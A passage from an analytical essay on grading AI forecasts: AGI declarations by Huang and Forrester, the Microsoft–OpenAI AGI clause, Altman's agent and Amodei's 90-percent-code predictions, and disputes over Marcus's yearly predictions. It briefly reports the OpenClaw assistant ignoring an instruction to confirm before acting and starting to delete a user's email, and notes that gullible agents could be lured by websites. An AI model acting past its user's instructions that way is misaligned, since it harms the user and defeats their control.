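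In August he told investors that AGI was a senseless milestone and that it had already arrived for certain tasks. On September 6, three days after Astra's release, he posted "AGI has arrived" on X and praised the model for being trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's chips. He gave no definition. "AGI for certain tasks" is also an odd phrase, because most people would call a system narrow if it is general only at certain tasks.

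Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". He also asked, according to Fortune (2026), whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang does, since Nvidia sells the chips that such models need, but that doesn't make his claim false. The missing definition is the bigger problem, because nobody can check the claim without one.

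Marcus also found support for his views in Astra. In a post that gleem quotes in *On Progress Toward AGI*, on a physics forum, he called the model impressive and, by several accounts, a genuine advance. For nearly a decade he had campaigned for symbolic world models, which represent a situation in explicit symbols that a program can manipulate. He found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that Astra builds and uses such models in some of its most impressive work. Forrester describes Astra writing its own Python libraries in the middle of a game, which may be an example of what Marcus meant.

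Huang and Marcus both welcomed Astra as proof of what they had been saying. Marcus has the better record, because he had argued for symbolic models long before Astra. But he had also written in *Game over. AGI is not imminent* that large language models are "not the royal road" to AGI. People who believe in bigger models can answer that Astra came out of OpenAI's largest training run so far, and that a language model has now learned to write the symbols itself. To separate the two views, Marcus would have had to say in advance whether a language model could learn to do this or whether engineers would have to design a separate symbolic component.

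### Moved goalposts and old ones

People who think AGI has arrived often accuse doubters of raising the standard for it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who argued that whenever machines match an ability that once seemed uniquely human, people start to see that ability as merely mechanical. This happened to chess after Deep Blue. Quattrociocchi and colleagues instead accuse companies and their admirers of lowering the standard.

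Showing that someone has changed their definition of general intelligence requires two dated statements by that person. Someone who wrote in 2015 that a machine would be generally intelligent once it could hold a conversation, and who now insists that it have a body, has changed their definition. Someone who asked for reliable performance in unfamiliar situations all along has kept the same definition and doesn't think any machine has met it yet. A whole field can seem to move the goalposts even when nobody in it changes their definition, because people with easy definitions declare success and stop arguing, leaving only those with strict definitions as doubters.

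People can also be right to change a definition. Chess programs could beat the world champion without being able to do much else, which was a good reason to stop treating chess as a test of general ability. Someone who changes a definition for this kind of reason should still admit that the machine passed the original test.

| Who made the claim | Reading of "general" | On record beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
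| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023 | Can do an open-ended range of tasks | They gave it along with the verdict |
| Chen and colleagues, February 2026 | Human breadth and depth, judged by behavior | They gave the levels along with the verdict |
| Quattrociocchi and colleagues, February 2026 | Robust and self-directed in new situations | In outline since 2007, with no threshold |
| Huang, March 2026 | Can build a billion-dollar company | Fridman supplied it in the same conversation |
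| Brockman, September 2026 | None in the remarks that reporters quoted | OpenAI's charter has had one since 2018 |
| Huang, September 2026 | None | No |

The skeptics fare somewhat better in this comparison. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reports that Marcus told an audience in December 2025 that language models would probably never deliver the promised revolution, so his doubts were not a response to Astra. But the 2007 definition he and his coauthors rely on describes general intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments. That ability comes in degrees, and until somebody says how much is enough, a skeptic can keep asking for more without changing the definition.

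Marcus may have done some of this himself. He helped develop the scored definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, which compares a model with a well-educated adult. Forrester complains that after Astra, Marcus turned instead to ten requirements he had named in a bet, several of which look more like superintelligence. Marcus is entitled to bet on a harder milestone than AGI, but if a model passes the scored definition and fails the bet, he will have to say which one he means by AGI.

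### Criteria written in advance

Unlike nearly everybody else in the dispute, Forrester had published its criteria in advance, in August 2025. It defined AGI as software that can act autonomously in pursuit of goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building software tools. It expected AGI to arrive in four stages, the first of which, "competent" AGI, would come between 2026 and 2030. Thirteen months later, it applied the criteria to Astra and announced that competent AGI had arrived.

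The criteria still left much to Forrester's judgment. Astra clearly builds tools. It learns within a session, but it needed OpenAI's special harness to do so, and Forrester decided this was just enough. Forrester rated collaboration the weakest of the three, since today's models do ask clarifying questions, "if unreliably". A stricter grader could have failed Astra on two of the three abilities under the same criteria, because they set no numerical thresholds.

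The stages also conflict with the definition of AGI. AGI is supposed to act autonomously across domains, but a "competent" system only needs to work within a specific domain under close supervision. Astra can therefore qualify as competent AGI without meeting the definition. Forrester wrote that this stage had come a year earlier than anybody thought remotely possible, although its own predicted range had started in 2026.

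### A panel to decide

Microsoft and OpenAI once had a more urgent reason to agree on what AGI is, because their contract depended on it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause from 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and became its preferred partner for selling "pre-AGI technologies". Once OpenAI reached AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to what came after. The definition in OpenAI's charter was too loose for this purpose. According to a 2024 news report that Willison cites, the companies had privately agreed in 2023 that AGI would count as achieved when OpenAI had systems that could earn its earliest investors the maximum profits they were entitled to, about $100 billion in total.

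A profit figure is easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but it doesn't measure how general a system is. A company could earn $100 billion from a narrow product, or invent a general system and lose money on it. The word "capable" also left room for argument about profits that nobody had earned yet. Until late 2025, as Fortune explains, OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI, which reportedly worried Microsoft.

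The two companies changed this on October 28, 2025. Under the terms Microsoft (2025) announced, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until that verification or through 2030, whichever came first, and its rights to models and products through 2032, whether or not AGI arrived.

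The agreement left the decision to a panel, but the announcement did not say who would sit on it, how the companies would choose its members or what test the panel would apply. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition and the process for applying it had not changed, but they did not publish the definition.

The arrangement lasted six months in that form. On April 27, 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced an amended agreement under which OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its license through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. AGI and the panel do not appear in the announcement. Willison concludes from the new wording that the AGI clause is gone, as does Foley (2026) in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. Neither company has said so outright, and the announcement does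 not cover what happened to the separate term on research methods. But the payments now end at a set date or cap instead of a disputed milestone, so what OpenAI owed Microsoft did not depend on whether Brockman was right when he welcomed reporters to the AGI era four months after the announcement.

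## Two predictions for 2025: agents at work and 90 percent of code

In early 2025, the heads of two leading AI companies each made a prediction about what AI would do within a year. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AI agents might start working in companies, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90 percent of code. An *agent* is an AI system that acts over many steps toward a goal, though people often use the word to mean something more specific. Both predictions were about the effects of similar technology over a similar period, but only Amodei gave a number.

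In "Reflections", a blog post from January, Altman wrote that the first AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 and "materially change the output of companies". On March 10, in the Council on Foreign Relations interview *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei described a world where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". In 12 months, he added, "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code".

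| Part | Altman, January 2025 | Amodei, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Agents join the workforce and change what companies produce | AI writes code |
| Population | "Companies", without saying which or how many | "The code", without saying whose |
| Measure | Missing | A share, without a unit |
| Threshold | "Materially" | 90 percent |
| Date | In 2025 | Between June 10 and September 10, 2025 |
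| Probability | "May" | "I think" |
| Judge | Missing | Missing |

### What Altman committed himself to

Altman's forecast uses the word "may", so no outcome could strictly refute it. It also refers only to "the first" agents, so a handful of cases would be enough to fulfil it. Coacci (2025), in *As workers fear for AI job cuts*, describes an agent at the consultancy McKinsey that watches an inbox for project proposals. A person still checks its work, but the time needed to review a project fell from 20 days to two. A lenient grader could mark the forecast true on this evidence. A stricter one could cite the same article's report that, according to the research firm Gartner, half of the companies that had planned to cut their customer service staff substantially by 2027 were abandoning those plans.

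In February 2025 Altman gave a fuller description. He imagined a software engineering agent that could do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience can do, on tasks of up to a couple of days, with a lot of human supervision. He called it a "real-but-relatively-junior virtual coworker". This description is fairly definite, and he published it before the outcome was known, but he said only that agents would "eventually" reach this level.

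In June he wrote that "2025 has seen the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive work". This claim no longer mentioned the workforce or the output of companies, so somebody could accept it and still think the January forecast had failed.

Other people made the forecast firmer than Altman had. Newport, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, recalls that Kevin Weil, OpenAI's product chief, said 2025 would be the year ChatGPT went from being very smart to doing things in the real world, such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. The news site Axios summed this up as "2025 is the year of AI agents". At the end of the year, people mostly judged that slogan, which has no "may" in it, rather than Altman's forecast.

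### The verdicts on agents

Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, concluded in January 2026 that "none of that ended up happening". He used "agent" to mean something that could be assigned projects as an employee could. He accepted that coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were impressive but found no equivalent for other kinds of work. ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI had released in July 2025 to carry out tasks in a web browser, once spent 14 minutes failing to pick a value from a drop-down menu on a real estate site.

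Newport's verdict depends partly on when the coding agents were released. He wrote that Claude Code and Codex had become good at programming "in previous years", so he counted them as a reason for optimism before 2025 rather than as an achievement of that year. But in his review of the year, *2025*, Willison (2025) says that Claude Code came out in February 2025 and OpenAI's cloud version of Codex in May. If those dates are right, the best evidence for Altman's forecast appeared in the year he named, though Newport would still be right about the hotel rooms.

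The Information, a technology news site, also judged that Altman had been too optimistic. It reported that ChatGPT Agent peaked at four million paying weekly users around its launch and fell below one million within a few months, and that OpenAI halved the revenue it expected from agents in 2025, to $1.4 billion. The company had wanted 10 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users to use the product. The peak was about 11 percent of paying users but less than 1 percent of all 680 million users, so even this target could be judged met or missed depending on which users were counted. Still, OpenAI had set a numerical target for this one agent product, while Altman's public forecast contained no numbers.

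Claude Code grew quickly over the same months. Willison reports that by December 2, 2025 it was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. One company's general-purpose agent was losing users while another's coding agent was among the fastest-growing products in the industry, so commentators on either side could cite facts that supported their view.

Altman had predicted a change in the output of companies, which none of these sources measured. Newport judged products, Willison judged usefulness, and The Information counted users and revenue. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, came closer when he told reporters in February 2026 that AI had not yet made its way into the business processes of large companies, according to poweredbyai.app's *OpenAI COO says 'we have not yet really seen AI penetrate enterprise business processes'* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with a material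 change in their output the year before. But Lightcap was promoting a new platform for building business agents, which gave him a reason to describe the market as largely untapped.

In May 2026 Altman said he had expected far more jobs to vanish by then and was "delighted to be wrong about this", according to Small's *Sam Altman Warned AI Could Lead to a 'Jobs Apocalypse'*. This admission doesn't settle the January forecast either way, because agents could change a company's output without eliminating any jobs.

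The longest timeline came from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel to think of an agent as an employee or intern you would hire. By that standard, he said, current agents "just don't work", and fixing them would take about a decade. Coacci's headline was that agents would need a decade "before they even work", although Karpathy was using Claude and Codex himself. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, quotes him saying that they were very good at routine code. On nanochat, an unusual project of his own, they kept misreading what he had written because they were biased toward the standard way of doing things.

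Karpathy's forecast is easier to check than Altman's because Karpathy listed things agents could not yet do, such as operate a computer or remember what users told them. Eleven months later GPT-6 Astra could do computer work, so that obstacle had largely gone long before the decade was up. But the model still did not retain what it had learned after a session ended.

### Willison's two definitions

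Simon Willison, a software developer with a long-running blog about language models, is the most useful source on this dispute because he made a prediction about agents, defined the term, later changed his definition, and dated each step.

| Date | What Willison wrote | What he meant by "agent" |
|---|---|---|
| January 10, 2025 | Agents will "fail to happen, again", except for coding and research assistants | An assistant that goes out into the world and acts for you |
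| September 18, 2025 | He will use the word from now on, with a fixed definition | A language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal |
| October 17, 2025 | He accepts 2025 as the year of agents | Tools in a loop |
| October 18, 2025 | Karpathy is using a different definition | Tools in a loop, as opposed to an employee |
| December 31, 2025 | "I was half right" | Both |
| January 5, 2026 | "With hindsight I did very badly" | Not stated |

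Willison called the meaning he used in January the "travel agent" definition, because people who describe such assistants tend to start with booking flights. He expected these assistants to fail because language models are gullible, and one with a credit card might buy from the first website that made it a tempting offer. He exempted coding and research assistants because they already worked.

The September definition is more technical. The model outputs a request, such as a search or a piece of code to run. The software around it carries out the request and returns the result, which the model uses to produce the next step, and this repeats until the goal is reached. In *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) explains that he had avoided the word for years because everybody seemed to mean something different by it. He once collected 211 definitions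 on Twitter, which an AI model sorted into 13 groups. He found OpenAI the worst source of confusion because it used the word inconsistently. Altman spoke of systems that do work for you independently, the product named ChatGPT agent automated a browser, and the company's toolkit for programmers came close to the September definition.

Willison's September definition made his forecast look worse. He had done rather well on his January wording, since general assistants disappointed in 2025 and coding and research assistants flourished. His headline prediction failed only under the September definition, by which agents had clearly arrived. He says he changed the definition because he wanted to be able to talk to other programmers.

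His grades for himself are therefore harsher than his text seems to deserve. He called himself "half right" for doubting the all-purpose assistant, but did not mention in that review that he had exempted coding agents in advance. Perhaps he felt the exemption didn't count for much, since he had said only that coding agents worked, not that they would become the biggest story of the year. The grade "very badly", which he gave in *Oxide and Friends Predictions 2026, today at 4pm PT* (Willison, 2026), also covered longer-range forecasts. One was that a film made with generative AI tools would win an Oscar within six years, and he had already discovered that one had won before he made the prediction.

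Timing also helped Willison. He made the prediction on January 6, 2025 and gave it a year. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that takes instructions by text message and acts on its user's accounts, began on November 25, 2025 and became very popular in late January 2026. It is much closer to the travel agent than anything OpenAI released in 2025. But he was right to worry about reliability. He quotes Summer Yue, who told OpenClaw to confirm before acting and then had to run to her computer to stop it deleting her email.

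When Willison read Karpathy's interview, he quickly saw that the two of them did not disagree. He wrote that agents able to replace a person and keep learning were definitely not coming in 2025, but that coding agents running tools in a loop were already here. By Chalmers' test, their dispute was verbal, and one blog post resolved it. Karpathy later moved toward the technical meaning, describing agents in February 2026 as an existing layer on top of language models, with OpenClaw and its imitators as the next layer up.

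Even if Altman and Newport agreed to count coding agents, they would still have to find out whether those agents changed what companies produced, and by how much, to settle their disagreement.

### From "the code" to Anthropic's code

Amodei made his prediction while answering a question about jobs. He said programmers would still have to specify what a program should do, choose its overall design and judge whether it was secure. AI would make them more productive as long as they still did those tasks, he said, but it would eventually take over the tasks too. He called coding the area where AI was progressing fastest and did not mention Anthropic's own code, so most listeners would have taken him to mean programming in general.

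Fortune (2025) wrote that week that AI would be writing "90% of all the code produced", and a photo caption said it would write all code within a year. The caption left out Amodei's "may", just as people had left out Altman's.

The Information checked the prediction in early September 2025, a few days before the six months were up, and reported that it had not come true. Its reporters asked Claude, Anthropic's own model, which gave the prediction an F. Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40 percent of all code, but only 20 to 25 percent of the code that went into real products. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but the true share of all code would have to be more than twice Claude's estimate for the prediction to be correct. A startup founder told the reporters that he would not be surprised if AI wrote or drafted 90 percent of the code for the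 visible parts of websites and apps, but he put the share far lower for the systems behind them.

Amodei then defended the prediction by pointing to Anthropic. In September he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code, and that people considered the prediction falsified "because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers". In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90 percent of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said it did "on many teams", but "not uniformly".

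MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* included the qualification "most teams" in its opening sentence but omitted it from the headline, which applied the figure to the whole company.

### Greenblatt's audit

That October, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, tried to find out whether Amodei was right. Redwood's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* sets out what he had to decide before he could grade the prediction.

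He first had to decide whose code to count. He chose the charitable reading, which counts only Anthropic's code, and noted that the prediction would look substantially worse if it covered all professional programming.

Then Greenblatt had to decide what counts as code. Programmers write a lot of code they never keep, such as a script they run once to rename some files. They *merge* what they want to keep into the shared code that colleagues use and the company may release. Greenblatt counted merged lines because he thought people usually mean those. He excluded the vast amounts of code that models generate during training. But he included code that people wouldn't have bothered to write without AI, as long as it was of a kind employees sometimes write.

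On that basis he estimated that AI wrote about 50 percent of Anthropic's merged code, and about 90 percent on a minority of teams. Counting all code that was at all useful, including scripts run only once, the company-wide share was probably closer to 90 percent than to 50. He therefore judged the prediction false, and said that Amodei had taken back the words "absolutely true" a moment later but had not clearly corrected them.

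Greenblatt and Amodei both thought that some teams had reached 90 percent and others had not. They disagreed about whether that made the prediction true, and somewhat about how common teams at 90 percent were, since "many teams" can still be a minority.

Readers have to take the 50 percent figure on trust, because Greenblatt based it on public remarks and private conversations with Anthropic employees. An employee had told a conference that the figure was 90 percent, which Greenblatt came to think was plainly false. He asked Anthropic to publish the number and explain how it was measured, perhaps in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model.

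### A little over one bit

Greenblatt also estimated how much the failure should count against Amodei. He had expected the prediction to fail, and he judged that he would have won "a little over 1 bit" from Amodei. A forecaster wins one bit by giving the actual outcome twice the probability that a rival gave it.

For the calculation, Greenblatt took "three to six months" to mean that Amodei saw a 50 percent chance of success by about four and a half months, and therefore about a 65 percent chance by six months. That leaves a 35 percent chance of failure. To lead by exactly one bit, Greenblatt would have needed to put the chance of failure at 70 percent. At 80 percent he would have led by 1.2 bits, and at 100 percent by only 1.5.

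This is modest evidence. Somebody who had trusted the two forecasters equally should now favor Greenblatt's view by slightly more than 2 to 1, which is less than the 3 to 1 from Ana's precise prediction about parcels. One missed deadline is not enough to dismiss a forecaster who claimed only moderate confidence.

Both probabilities are also reconstructions. Amodei never said 65 percent, and Greenblatt wrote that he would have won about a bit if he had given a full set of probabilities at the time. He made that estimate after he knew the outcome, and the students who predicted Nixon's trips remembered their forecasts as better than they had been once they knew the outcome. If Greenblatt would have given failure a 60 percent probability, his lead shrinks to 0.8 bits.

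He did commit to a new date range. He thought that reaching 90 percent, measured in a reasonable way, would take 9 to 15 months from the original prediction, which means between December 2025 and June 2026.

### The figures in 2026

The reported share of code written by AI rose in 2026, but the figures varied. In *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, Nolan (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, as saying in January that AI wrote all of his code and "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company-wide figure was between 70 and 90 percent. Figures were much lower outside the leading AI companies. Microsoft's head had put its share at about 30 percent in April 2025, and a study in *Science* found that AI wrote about 29 percent of Python functions from the United States on the code-sharing site GitHub.

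Amodei discussed the prediction again a few weeks later with Patel, the podcaster who had interviewed Karpathy. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he says of it, "That happened, at least at some places". He said he had made the prediction eight or nine months earlier, but it had been about eleven. He also described it as a prediction about *lines* of code, a unit he had not mentioned in 2025. These are small slips, but dating the prediction later also moves its deadline later, and people tend to misremember in that direction.

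On March 13, 2026, a year after the first headlines, the blogger John Gruber revisited the prediction, which he had put in his calendar expecting a laugh. Instead, in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), he concluded that Amodei was "not exactly right" only because Amodei had made it sound too simple, and that AI might well be writing 90 percent or more of all new lines of code.

Gruber suspected that people were writing about as many lines of code as before, while AI was producing apps and tools that nobody would otherwise have written. AI's share of the code alone doesn't show how much human coding it has replaced. If people keep writing 100 lines a day and AI adds 900, AI's share is 90 percent, but it has replaced no human-written lines. If people used to write 1,000 lines a day and now write 100 while AI writes the other 900, AI's share is also 90 percent, but it has replaced 900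 lines that people used to write.

Anthropic's own figures don't show which of these was happening. According to a 2026 article from the Council on Foreign Relations, AI wrote 80 percent of the company's code, and the typical engineer produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as two years before. If both figures count the same code, the 20 percent written by people would be 1.6 times that engineer's entire earlier output. Engineers with such capable tools would be unlikely to write more by hand than before, so the two figures probably measure different things.

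In October 2026, Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude had written over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. The filing is better evidence than a remark on stage because a company faces legal consequences for misleading investors.

### Late, wrong or true of one company

Whether Amodei was simply a year early depends on whose code is counted and what counts as code.

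| Reading of "90 percent of the code" | At the deadline in September 2025 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code at Anthropic | False, since Greenblatt put it at about 50 percent in October | Over 90 percent of contributions in September 2026 |
| All useful code at Anthropic | Uncertain, but probably closer to 90 percent than to 50 | Probably true |
| Merged code on some Anthropic teams | Probably true, by Greenblatt's account | True |
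| All code everywhere | False, with estimates of 20 to 40 percent | Gruber thought it might be true in March 2026, but he had no count |

It is fair to say that merged code at Anthropic reached 90 percent late. The company reported passing that level 18 months after the prediction, and Amodei had allowed at most six months. Greenblatt also seems to have been too optimistic, though by much less, because his range ended in June 2026 and the reported figure was 80 percent at around that time. Amodei was right about the cause, rapid progress in AI's ability to program, which is one of the conditions under which "I was off on timing" is a sound defense.

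It is fair to call the prediction wrong as most listeners understood it in March 2025. Six months later, AI was nowhere near writing 90 percent of the world's code. Even if the industry did reach that level in 2026, the prediction was still wrong because it had a deadline.

If a prediction is true of one company, that is weak evidence that it is true of others. Anthropic builds the tool, and Greenblatt notes that its staff may use AI as much as possible partly to learn what it can do. They also didn't need to persuade a legal department to approve it. In January 2026, Anthropic's reported share of AI-written code was two to three times the figures for Microsoft and for American code on GitHub. Amodei could reasonably have predicted that Anthropic would get there first and others would follow, but that is a different prediction from the one he made.

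Amodei also said that in 12 months, which meant by March 2026, we "may" be in a world where AI writes "essentially all of the code". If the spokesperson's range was right, this had not happened for merged code at Anthropic. But Amodei had said only "may", so, like Altman, he can't be shown to have been wrong. Greenblatt, who was otherwise severe, pointed out that people often quoted this part as a firm expectation.

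### What the number and the date fixed

Because Amodei had predicted 90 percent, he couldn't call 50 percent a success. To defend the prediction, he had to say whose code he was now talking about, and Benioff could expose the gap with one question. Amodei had also given a date, so Gruber and The Information knew when to check. With the number and the date, Greenblatt could estimate the size of the error, and anyone could work out that Anthropic reached 90 percent about a year late. Nobody can do the same for Altman's prediction. Agents may have materially changed the output of companies in 2025, or in 2026, or not yet, and no published figure would make Altman and Newport agree.

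Both sides could also claim they were right about code, because the prediction didn't specify whose code counted, what unit to measure it in, or who would judge the result. Nearly all the figures for Anthropic came from its own employees, and in January 2026 Cherny's company-wide figure differed from the company spokesperson's. Outsiders can examine public code on GitHub, but they can't see what a private company merges.

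Better wording would not have settled how much the percentage matters. Amodei told Benioff that Anthropic's teams had become roughly ten times as productive. Greenblatt guessed that even at 90 percent, productivity would less than double, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. A reader of his post objected that engineers are responsible for the quality of what they merge, and would have been surprised by a gain of less than four times. All three could have agreed on the share of lines that AI wrote. Patel raised a similar doubt, noting that compilers, which translate a programmer's text into machine instructions, have in a sense written all the code for decades.

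Amodei agreed with Patel on this. He called 90 percent of lines "a very weak criterion" and put it at the bottom of a scale:

1. AI writes 90 percent of the lines of code.
2. AI writes all of them.
3. AI does 90 percent of a software engineer's tasks from start to finish, including testing and writing memos.
4. AI does all of the tasks that engineers have today.
5. Companies need 90 percent fewer software engineers.

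He complained that people had mistaken the first for the last. He said he expected the last to happen but gave no date.

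## Predictions about the pace of progress, graded by opposing readers

Altman and Amodei each made a prediction about a particular kind of work. A prediction that AI as a whole will advance quickly or slowly is harder to grade, because progress has no single unit and most years bring some results that suggest fast progress and others that suggest slow progress. Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, publishes such predictions every year. He gave himself full marks for 2024, while another grader gave him less than half.

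### Seven predictions, two totals

On March 10, 2024, Marcus posted seven short predictions for the year on Twitter. OpenAI's GPT-4 was then a year old, and people were waiting for its successor. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus judged all seven to have been "pretty much right on the money", with a "possible asterisk" for o3, a model OpenAI had announced in December but not released.

In 2025 Marcus asked Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, to critique the list, and Habryka gave it 3.25 out of 7. He graded a prediction by writing down its opposite and asking which version looked more accurate in hindsight. In the table, a "moat" is an advantage that protects a company from competitors, and "hallucinations" are false statements that a model presents as fact.

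| Marcus's prediction | Habryka's opposite | Mark | Habryka's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 10 models at GPT-4's level | Fewer than 7 or more than 10 | 0.35 | He counted over 20 |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | A massive advance | 0 | Reasoning models |
| Price wars | Companies seldom have to cut prices | 1 | True enough, though too loose to judge properly |
| Very little moat for anyone | Leading companies are secure | 0.8 | Unclear, leaning true |
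| No robust solution to hallucinations | None given | 1 | Plainly true |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | Near zero, or among the fastest in US history | 0 | Every company was trying to use AI |
| Modest profits, split 7 to 10 ways | Very low or very high profits, or very few or very many winners | 0.1 | Nvidia's profits were huge, and a few companies took most of the money |

Habryka allowed that somebody could reasonably argue for 4 out of 7, but thought 5 would be a stretch.

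Writing down the opposite of a prediction is useful because the grader has to say what failure would have looked like, but the grader also chooses that opposite. Marcus predicted modest adoption, so brisk adoption would have proved him wrong, yet Habryka's version lets the prediction fail only at the extremes. That was generous to Marcus, but he still got zero because Habryka thought AI had reached one of those extremes. The method also doesn't account for how surprising a prediction was. Marcus earned a full point for predicting that models would still make things up, which hardly anybody doubted.

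Several of the low marks depend on what Habryka counted. For the first prediction, he used a list from the research group Epoch AI of models trained with about as much computing power as GPT-4. He named 20 from 2024, but they came from only 11 companies. If Marcus meant rival companies, as his phrase "split 7-10 ways" suggests, he missed the top of his range by one. Marcus conceded that the number was too low, but said that only about two such models had existed when he made the prediction. A commenter pointed out that people in Habryka's circle had expected dozens since mid-2023, so they found Marcus's number timid even though he had thought it bold. Marcus would have been right by either count if he had written "7 or more".

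In assessing the prediction about profits, Habryka counted Nvidia, which he said was making more than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on their operations. Marcus's review leaves out hardware companies because they profit from chips rather than models. The original prediction doesn't mention hardware companies, but Marcus's reading is the more natural one, and even a commenter who otherwise sided with Habryka accepted it. That reading doesn't make the whole prediction correct, though, because Marcus also wrote that most of the companies had lost money, which would leave little profit to split 7 to 10 ways.

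Marcus's prediction of "modest lasting corporate adoption" is ambiguous without a comma. Habryka read it as adoption that is both modest and lasting, but it could mean that only a modest amount will last. On Habryka's reading, the evidence against Marcus is fairly good. Surveys by the US Chamber of Commerce and the Census Bureau found that firms' use of AI was growing by more than 70 percent a year, though use can grow that fast and still be low. On the other reading, a grader has to know which projects will survive, and nobody could know that a few months after the year ended. Marcus replied that many corporations had *tried* AI, but "proofs of concept are not adoption".

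One commenter disputed even the prediction of "price wars", which both men marked as correct, noting that a ChatGPT subscription still cost $20 a month, as it had in 2023. Another replied that $20 now bought a far better product.

### "No massive advance"

The sharpest exchange was over the second prediction. It predicted no massive advance, with "no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5" in brackets. A reader can treat the bracketed text as the test of the prediction or as an illustration of it. Either way, the reader would have reached the same verdict if GPT-5 had arrived and impressed everyone, or if nothing much had happened.

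OpenAI did not release a model called GPT-5 in 2024, but it released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. In December it announced results for o3, a stronger reasoning model. Habryka thought this was roughly the biggest advance since the transformer, the design behind modern language models. He treated the main clause as the prediction and marked it false.

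Marcus called the grading an "incredibly uncharitable read" and said this item annoyed him most. "Practically everybody thought GPT-5 was imminent", he wrote, and he had taken a risk by saying it was not. He said he had set an explicit standard that OpenAI did not meet, yet Habryka gave him "zero credit".

Prediction markets from the time partly support Marcus's claim that people thought GPT-5 was imminent. In January 2024, a market gave a 76 percent chance that GPT-5 would come out before January 2025, and by May the median forecast for its release was December, so most forecasters expected it within the year. But if "imminent" means within a few months, Marcus was wrong about what people thought. Markets never put the chance of a 2023 release above 13 percent, and in the last three months of that year they put it between 2 and 7 percent.

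The January price gives a rough idea of how much credit Marcus could claim. If he had put the chance of no GPT-5 in 2024 at 80 percent, when the market put it at 24 percent, he would have won about 1.7 bits, which is more than Greenblatt won from Amodei. But he gave no probability. He had also allowed that GPT-5 might come out and be disappointing, so he may not have been confident that there would be no release that year.

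Some of Habryka's readers took Marcus's side. One said he had grown steadily more pessimistic about language models over 2024, at least until the Chinese company DeepSeek's release in late December. Another argued that a better base model improves everything built on it, while reasoning models failed at much the same tasks as their predecessors. A third thought the prediction mostly false, but pointed out that OpenAI later sold a different o3 from the one it announced in December, so outsiders could not tell how good the announced version was. A fourth noted that an advanced version of o1 was already on sale in December and did far better than the previous year's best model at science questions, competition mathematics and programming.

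Nobody in this exchange disputed what OpenAI had released. They disagreed about whether large gains in mathematics and code amount to a massive advance, which depends on what the words mean. They also disagreed about whether those gains would spread to other kinds of work. That was a real question about the future, but neither Marcus in his list nor Habryka in his marks addressed it.

Another problem with Marcus's preferred measure is that it depended on OpenAI's choice of names. If the company had called o1 "GPT-5", his prediction of "no GPT-5" would have been wrong, and he would have had to argue that the model was disappointing. One commenter believed that OpenAI had originally meant GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, to be GPT-5. Another replied that 4.5 was the natural name because the model used about ten times the computing power of GPT-4, whereas a full step in the numbering had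 always meant about a hundred times.

One commenter proposed a better wording, which predicted that nobody would publicly release a system in 2024 that was as far ahead of GPT-4 in broad ability as GPT-4 was ahead of GPT-3, with the gain apparently coming from more pretraining. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The words "publicly release" exclude o3, and "pretraining" excludes reasoning models. A grader would still have to compare the size of the two leaps, but the commenter thought the prediction would have been "relatively clearly correct".

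He also thought hardly anybody he knew would have disputed it, since the growth in computing power pointed to something like a GPT-4.65 by the end of the year. With the precise version, Marcus would have been indisputably right, but about something his critics also believed. He and his critics disagreed about whether some method other than pretraining would produce a leap, and the list did not include a prediction about that.

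### Marcus's lists for 2025 and 2026

Marcus made 25 predictions for 2025 and sorted them into high, medium and low confidence. He later counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions as correct. A well-calibrated forecaster who used "high confidence" to mean 95 percent would expect about that result, though Marcus did not attach a number to the phrase.

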